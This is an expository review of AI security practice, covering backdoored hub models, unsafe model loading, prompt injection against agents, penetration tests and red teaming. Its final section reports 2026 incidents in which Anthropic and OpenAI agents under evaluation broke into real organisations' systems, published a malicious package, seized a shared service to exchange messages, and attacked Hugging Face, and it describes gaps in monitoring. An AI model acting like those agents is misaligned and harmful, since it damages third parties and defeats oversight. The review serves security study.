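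A red team report could convince a sceptical manager more easily than an argument about labels. The team could add 400 false records to a copy of the training data, train a model and show her the stolen card going through. Of the 12 professionals, one recommended that companies hire attackers and another recommended "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. Purple teaming would mean fewer handovers, because the people who find a weakness would explain it directly to those who have to fix it. However, the paper cites an analysis that found red teaming of generative AI to serve more as a regulatory check than as a real solution to its security problems.

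If the supplier confirms that somebody changed the labels, its other customers need to know too. A report of "data poisoning at a supplier" would not help another bank find the affected records unless it also gave the kind of payment, the amount, the dates of the affected files and how the attacker got access. Bieringer and colleagues have proposed a taxonomy for AI security incidents, a common set of categories that would let people compare reports from different organisations. They had earlier found that reporters lacked practical standards, so a taxonomy is needed, but it is unclear whether companies will use it. The bank also has reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed report could embarrass its supplier and show criminals which payments the bank failed to check.

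## Teams that build on downloaded models, language models and agents

Suppose the bank wants an assistant that reads customers' dispute letters and pays small refunds. Training a language model from scratch would cost too much, so the team downloads one from a public hub, a website where people share finished models, and connects it to tools for looking up payments and making refunds.

Some of the earlier precautions no longer work. The data engineer who noticed the odd gift-card labels could compare them with older files, but nobody at the bank can inspect the data that the downloaded model learned from. Loading some kinds of model file also runs code that the file's author put there. Once in service, the assistant reads letters from anyone with an account, including people who want refunds they are not owed. Renting a model from a provider removes only the risk of loading the file.

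### Choosing a model by its popularity

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* is an early study of how people choose such models. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 users of Hugging Face, the largest hub. They invited the users who had uploaded the most models, so the participants were unusually experienced, each having contributed between 4 and 2,500 models. Most took a ready-made model and trained it further on data for their own task.

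Almost all of them considered a model's popularity important. One thought a model with "lots of downloads" was a good place to start. They often picked models from companies such as Google and Meta because they believed these companies cleaned their data carefully. They then tried a few candidates and compared the results.

A model's popularity is decent evidence that it works, because thousands of users would probably notice if it didn't. It is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because a million people could use a backdoored model without noticing a problem if none of them used the trigger.

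When asked about the difficulties of reusing models, ten participants mentioned missing information, nine mentioned models that performed differently from what their authors claimed, and three mentioned security or privacy risks. The nine who didn't mention these risks may still have known about them, since the question was about difficulties in general. One of the three worried that somebody could train a model "with malicious intents". Another participant said that most training logs were missing, which made it hard to know how a model had been made.

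Jiang and colleagues also checked how well the hub let users confirm who had made a model. Of 6,243 organisations with accounts, only 199 (3.2%) had verified their identity. Of 63,182 model repositories copied in August 2022, 132 (0.2%) contained changes cryptographically signed to show who made them. Even the ninth most downloaded model, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card documenting it. These figures are from 2022, when users who trusted a well-known name often had no easy way to check that a model really came from it.

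### Loading a file that may run code

The risk from the file itself depends on its format. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and a malicious author can add instructions that do something else. Newer formats describe the model as data, and some libraries have a setting that is supposed to block any code in the file, such as "safe_mode" in Keras and "weights_only" in PyTorch. The PyTorch setting loads only the learned numbers, so the user has to get the code that defines the model separately.

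In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined Keras and Skops, a model-sharing library whose developers also promise secure loading. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a malicious file run any code the attacker chose. The maintainers responded with fixes, but Google's security team told the researchers that a completely safe mode wasn't really possible in Python, because loading an untrusted model is like running an untrusted program.

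The researchers then surveyed people who use these libraries, without telling them that the survey was about security. Of the 62 who completed it, 53 had experience of loading or sharing models. They rated how comfortable they would be running four short scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort:

| Script | Average comfort | Worried that the file could run code |
|---|---|---|
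| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

In both the first and third rows, a malicious file can run any code because the setting is off, yet 44 people worried about this for Keras and only 28 for PyTorch. A likely reason is that "safe_mode=False" sounds dangerous and "weights_only=False" doesn't. Many of these respondents knew that model files can contain code, but whether they thought of it seems to have depended on the setting's name.

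Digregorio and colleagues conclude that security labels give users more confidence than the protection deserves. This is plausible, but the ratings alone don't prove it. Turning safe_mode on does block some attacks, so it is reasonable for people to feel more comfortable with it on, and they could hardly have known about vulnerabilities that had only just become known. Showing them two scripts that differed in a single word also drew attention to that word.

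Security expertise seems to have made people more cautious. Of the 9 security specialists in the survey, 4 still worried about code with safe_mode on, compared with 4 of the other 44 respondents. With so few specialists, this is only weak evidence, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

Hubs also scan uploaded files for malicious code, and 39 of the 53 respondents said this would make them more comfortable. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their own malicious files and some harmless ones to test the scanners, several weeks after the vulnerabilities had become public:

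| Files uploaded | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both malicious files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" for a format it had no rules for, and the hub labelled the files "Safe" as a result. The researchers chose the files to probe the scanners for weaknesses, so the table doesn't give the scanners' error rate for ordinary uploads. It does help to interpret the earlier finding that, in 2022, the hub's general malware scanner had not flagged a single model. Digregorio and colleagues explain that this scanner was never designed to detect attacks that exploit ML libraries.

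The bank could load the file on an isolated machine with no customer data and no internet connection, which would limit the damage even if the label were wrong. But the bank still would not know whether the model's weights contained a backdoor.

### Developers of agents at IBM

The third change is that the application reads text written by strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. Microsoft's security response centre described the indirect form, in which the injected instructions are in a document or web page instead of the user's message, as one of the most common techniques in real incidents.

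In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 developers at IBM what they considered risky about the agents they were building. The developers came from different product teams, and all had already worked on reducing such risks. Before the interview, each developer received a list of eight principles, including reliability, fairness, and privacy and security, and chose the three that were most concerning for their product. During the hour-long interview, they discussed their choices, ranked five risks, and drew a diagram of one risk showing its causes, its consequences and the controls against each.

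Nineteen of the 35 talked about inaccurate models, 14 about agents leaking company secrets or personal data, and three about attackers gaining access to an agent. The paper also counts ten developers under "attacks on resources", but this category includes damage that agents do without any attacker. The paper's example is an agent that the company's security team flagged for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder.

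There is no separate count of developers who mentioned prompt injection, but individual developers did bring it up. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step". Another worried that a malicious prompt could let someone tamper with the agent's tools. These remarks show that some developers understood the threat, but not how many did. A developer who had chosen reliability, fairness and accountability from the list would also have had less reason to talk about attackers.

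Developers typically wrote the rules for an agent into its prompt, for example telling it to respect users' permissions or not to share certain information with outside tools. Eight worried that the agent might break these rules, and one concluded that they were "not really constraints". Others put limits outside the model. Nine controlled which data or tools an agent could access, and 11 filtered its inputs or outputs. One developer prevented an agent with access to a confidential sales database from using it together with Google Search, so that the data could not end up in a search query.

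Another common control was to have a second model check the first. However, 17 of the 35 worried that controls could be inconsistent, in many cases because they relied on language models themselves. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose one dishonest letter in ten gets the bank's assistant to approve a refund it shouldn't, and a second model misses one such refund in five. If the two models fail independently, the share of dishonest letters that succeed is

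0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%

If each letter independently has a 2% chance of success, a customer who sends 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once. If wording that gets past the first model usually gets past the second as well, the success rate for a single letter rises back towards 10%. An ordinary program that blocks any refund larger than the original payment would limit the loss however badly both models performed.

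Fifteen developers described risks they had little control over, either because another team had built the component or because they considered the risk outside their job. In one case, another team's tool had a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround. Developers also disagreed about whether the people who use an agent are to blame when it fails. One called the agent "just a tool" and said the office worker was to blame if it worked badly, while another thought it would be wrong to fire an employee for the agent's mistake.

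The most common obstacle was the extra engineering work that controls required, which 22 developers mentioned. Twelve said that controls made the agent less capable or less useful, since an agent with fewer tools can do less. This differs from the loss of accuracy that Mink's participants expected from defences. A classifier with a defence still does the same job, perhaps a little worse, but an agent that has to ask permission for every step may no longer save anyone work.

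All of this comes from people who had already dealt with risks, at one company with an AI ethics board and its own governance tools. Developers elsewhere may well know less. Studying more companies doesn't automatically correct for this. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents for software engineering, draws on 20 interviews at 12 organisations, but it also focused on large technology companies because these tend to adopt agents early.

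Two other interview studies cover related subjects. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports on interviews with AI developers in Europe about privacy risks, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners about how they answer agents' permission requests.

### What two teams relied on before a penetration test

Penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, can reveal security controls that don't work, which interviews can't. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The researchers thought stricter coding standards and formal reviews might have made these products safer than open-source agents, but in both tests they managed to run their own code on the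 servers that hosted the agents.

The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, and proposes corrections. A project's owner starts it by attaching a tag to a report. Afterwards, the testers asked the developers what they had relied on for security:

| What the developers relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The owner's approval, given by tagging the report | A report can contain text that the web page doesn't display but the model reads |
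| Lists of allowed and forbidden commands | Some allowed commands can start other programs |
| The company's existing cloud security | The agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, so monitoring did not flag them |

The developers regarded the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner was agreeing to have a bug fixed, and could not see the instruction a stranger had hidden in the report. The bank would have the same problem if a clerk approved refunds after reading a letter on screen while the assistant read hidden text in the file.

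These developers overlooked a channel open to the public, as did P12 in the drawing study, who relied on Google's cloud. The existing defences were designed to detect outside intruders.

The second product let customers design their own chatbot agents. It placed few restrictions on the code these agents could run, because its makers assumed that customers would add safeguards before deploying them. The language model once classed a request as possibly unsafe but carried it out anyway. The testers could also run code through a tool that bypassed the model, so a safer model would not have prevented this.

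From this experience, Eykholt and colleagues claim that developers often leave security to the language model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to end users who can't fully judge the risk. They didn't survey developers, and two products are too few to show how often this happens. Their two cases support the claim about users quite well, since one team relied on the owner's tag and the other on its customers. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim about prompts, since the developers they interviewed wrote permissions and other rules into prompts. IBM employees worked on both studies, so this agreement could partly reflect one company's way of working.

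The researchers recommend isolating the code that an agent runs, giving it access only to what the current task needs, filtering its inputs and outputs, and logging what it does. They don't expect typical developers to become experts in these measures, so they want ready-made protections, such as an isolated environment with secure settings, that a developer can add with a simple command.

This is a sensible answer to the lack of time and knowledge that practitioners have reported since 2020. But the survey about safe_mode suggests that a name like "secure sandbox" might reassure a team enough that it stops thinking about what the agent can still do inside the sandbox. The bank's assistant, for example, could pay a fraudulent refund even from a perfectly isolated environment, because it is designed to pay refunds.

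Too many options can also cause problems. Eykholt and colleagues also studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as of February 2026. Its developers had added many layers of protection, but the rules about who and what to allow applied at several levels, and it was hard to tell which rule took precedence. A user could easily write a valid rule that didn't do what they intended. The main session also ran without isolation by default.

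### Benchmarks and red teams

Ten of the 35 IBM developers said they struggled to assess their agents' risks. The developer of a legal assistant said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another couldn't get enough examples from the client's field. A third worried that controlled tests would miss the unexpected things that happen in a live system. These are mainly problems of judging quality, but they also make attacks harder to notice, because a team that can't recognise a wrong answer can't count how often an attacker causes one.

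Microsoft's red team published lessons in 2025 from testing 100 generative AI products. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) highlights that automation lets testers cover more ground, that human oversight is still essential, and that red teaming is fundamentally different from benchmarking. A benchmark gives every system the same tests so that people can compare scores, while a red team looks for any attack that works on one particular product, its tools, its permissions or the people who approve its actions.

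The GitHub assistant's developers based its list of allowed commands on those the agent often used in benchmark tests. The tests showed which commands were useful for fixing bugs, but not what an attacker could do with them, and several turned out to be dangerous.

Teams that reuse someone else's attack examples may run into a similar problem. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews with people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, several of whom were students. A shared dataset saves work and can reveal that a model is vulnerable to known attacks. But it was written for other products, so it won't include dispute letters designed to get a refund from the bank's assistant, and someone at the bank would have to write them.

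### Security staff who use language models

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the departments that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The participants were seven analysts, nine engineers, three red team members and six managers or heads of security. They came from 17 organisations, and all had used language models. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average.

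Participants first used a digital whiteboard to list anything a language model could do in their work. They placed each idea on a grid by impact and feasibility. Next, they drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow and argued against their own design. The interviewer presented five risks only after these steps, and asked how likely and how serious each would be in that workflow.

| Risk presented | How participants reacted |
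|---|---|
| Over-reliance on the model's answers | Rated highest in almost all interviews, because a missed attack could do great harm |
| Hallucination (invented or wrong information) | A majority called the impact critical, and about half blamed a lack of context about the organisation |
| Data leakage | Serious, but almost all thought that running the model on their own servers would easily solve it |
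| Model drift (performance that worsens as conditions change) | Manageable |
| Bias | Little interest, and many dismissed it |

The brainstorming produced 15 uses. Participants liked models for writing reports and summarising news about threats, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. They preferred to have a person check the output, but a few admitted that they did not always do this. One manager described how people skip a check once because it is easier, then keep skipping it. If security professionals find it hard to keep checking, the bank can't rely on a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day to check each one carefully.

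The researchers left prompt injection and data poisoning off the list because they wanted to discuss consequences instead of methods of attack. Many participants brought them up anyway and were very concerned. Red team members worried most about models with powerful permissions. One had found a badly configured assistant that revealed the salaries of all employees. Another pointed out that an attacker can still target a model on the organisation's own servers, and asked for response plans for attacks on language models. Microsoft's researchers had already found such plans missing in 2020.

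One engineer considered the risk high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. This is reasonable if only employees can supply text, but a private model may also read material from outside. One participant's organisation used a language model to analyse more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter. Any of the senders could have hidden an instruction in an email without access to the model.

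The interviews show that by 2025 and 2026 some security staff recognised attacks on language models without seeing them on a list. In 2020, one of the analysts Microsoft interviewed called attacks on models "futuristic". This doesn't prove that security staff in general have learned more, because Thurner and colleagues selected people who already used language models, and they say only that "many" raised such attacks, without giving a number. Participants also did tasks during the interview, such as arguing against their own design and rating the five risks, that may have made them think harder about what could go wrong.

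The study reveals even less about the people who build models and agents. Its participants were security experts who mostly used models others had made, and some said they didn't really understand how these worked. By contrast, the data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed knew their models but often did not know how anyone would attack them. At the bank, the security analyst may be able to explain how a letter could carry hidden instructions, and the developer knows which tools the assistant can use after reading it. To work out what a dishonest customer could gain, they would have to talk before the assistant goes into service.

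## Security incidents at AI laboratories in 2026: stated causes and who was told

OpenAI and Anthropic have the specialists that most of the interviewed companies lacked. In 2026 both published detailed accounts of security failures during work on their own models. The accounts come closer than any interview study to following a warning through a company, because they record who noticed a problem, who heard about it, and when.

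In all of these cases, agents that the companies were testing or training went beyond their tasks and got into other organisations' systems. No outsider attacked a model, so the cases offer evidence about how companies handle warnings but not about how well they resist poisoning or model stealing. The companies wrote most of the accounts themselves, while legislators were questioning them and the Australian government was considering whether one breach had broken the law.

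### Anthropic: a test environment with an open connection

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. An outside partner built some of these tests as capture-the-flag exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven test runs, Claude got into the systems of real organisations. In one of those runs, it also published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

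| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its test records |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while collecting records for outside investigators |
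| 31 August | Anthropic describes what it has changed |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

Anthropic's July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), is the reason many reports still give April as the start of the incidents. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. According to The State of AI, an industry news site, two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed the intrusion either.

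A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, gives the start date of the review. In it, Casar's office complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic largely conceded this in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards.

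The post doesn't give the size of that sample, but a small one could easily have missed all seven runs. A random 10% sample of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9^7) of including at least one of the seven, and a 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance. The reviewing software would also have had to identify what had happened in the run.

Anthropic blamed the configuration error on a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Perhaps each side thought the other had closed the connection. The August post leaves out who was supposed to check, whether the partner ever noticed anything, how the news reached Anthropic's leaders, and when each affected organisation heard.

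Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents within a week of starting its review. In July it called them closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had apparently believed the real targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the set that contained the January case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

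Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It now has software that stops a test and then alerts a person if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also asked its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed, confirm that the exercise can be solved, list in the prompt what the model may and may not touch, and monitor each run live.

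### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the alert of 27 June

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, but they began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models.

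Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | What the team did about it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test and see the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Whether they told anyone more senior |
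| 5 July | The shared service has failed. Responders find that agents had taken control of it and shut it down | Whether they knew about the June alert |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells the service's developer, JFrog, about the software flaw | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Whether any alert reached OpenAI's staff |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes news of the attack | |
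| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to another hacking test | |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the two, tells Hugging Face and begins containment | When its chief executive first heard |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | |

Hugging Face itself noticed the attack. It cut off the agents on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised its report. It then went to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

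By early July, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed the tests, but the agents were exchanging messages again on 8 July.

The report doesn't explain why the news went no further. One plausible reason is that the alert came from a hacking test, where people expect hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Twenty-three days passed between the June alert and the call to Hugging Face.

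METR's investigation can't settle what happened inside the company. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the agent records they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR received free use of the models but no other compensation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, though METR writes that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

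METR therefore provides good independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI has given an account of what employees knew and decided. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's outside lawyers.

OpenAI's new rules address the decision of 27 June. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams have to take part, and who may stop a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Parts of this were still in development in August.

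### The Medicare portal: from a test run to the Prime Minister's office

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reports no evidence that it reached patient records. This case has the best record of how news of the incident spread, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published on 1 December, builds a timeline from them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying Guardian reports, adds the contacts with OpenAI and with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

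| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning | The agent gets into the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | No entry in the timeline |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check of the inbox |
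| 14 September | Staff start to test the claim, and the head of information security alerts other technology executives |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | By now the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the Australian Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government. The timeline doesn't show who at OpenAI decided to wait, or when the company's leaders first heard.

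The email was reasonably clear. It named the affected page, described what the model had been able to do, listed what OpenAI had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing. But it went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It also called the matter a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff spent their first working days finding out whether the flaw existed, although OpenAI was reporting that its agent had already used it. Staff would probably have passed on an email headed "our agent entered your system on 18 June" faster.

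OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the reason for the delay was that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said people chose that inbox because they saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

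OpenAI now intends to notify affected parties even when it has only partial information. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had reported a more recent breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting.

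Anthropic's experience supports giving early notice, even though its first account, in July, contained mistakes. Those mistakes were mainly about why Claude had acted as it did, and an organisation can close a security hole and change its passwords without knowing that. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August which portal its agent had entered and explained the rest later.

### How the causes compare with the interviews

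Practitioners in the interviews often relied on somebody else's safeguards, and Anthropic's case fits this pattern best. The banking manager trusted a security team he or she had never worked with, and Anthropic made much the same mistake when it trusted a partner's closed test environment. Anthropic's staff knew far more than the manager about the possible dangers, but that didn't help because nobody checked the connection. OpenAI's case fits less well because the barrier that failed was largely the company's own.

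None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed reported monitoring a live model for attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic did monitor, but with similar gaps. OpenAI used software to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly in internal programming work, not research tests. OpenAI claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested this claim. When Anthropic tested its own new monitors of this kind on its past incidents, they missed the most serious of the first three, although a separate system that blocks actions in real time caught it.

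On 27 June the alert worked but people decided to carry on, so better monitoring would not have been enough. The interviews were unlikely to uncover this problem because the participants had no such alerts to misjudge. Anthropic reports a similar problem in its training work, where reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use for too long. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, doubt is a reason to stop. But if pauses become frequent and expensive, staff will be under pressure to call alerts false, so the rule will work only if someone later checks the alerts they dismissed.

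Unclear responsibility is harder to establish, because neither company names it outright as a cause. OpenAI's remedies suggest it, since they include writing down who can stop a test or notify an outsider, and the company would have less need to do so if this were already clear. OpenAI also reports that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into either safety or security incidents, and that responding to it could require several specialist teams. In the interviews, people often named another department as responsible. Responsibility can also be unclear when several departments have a plausible claim to the same problem, as they did at OpenAI.

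Practitioners expected shortages of time, money and specialists to stand in their way, but these shortages explain much less here. In April, three months before its disclosure, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. The effort covered its computing clusters, staff accounts and internal agents, but it missed the tests that partners ran. The engineers may have prevented other incidents, but the published cases are all failures, so they can't show how many.
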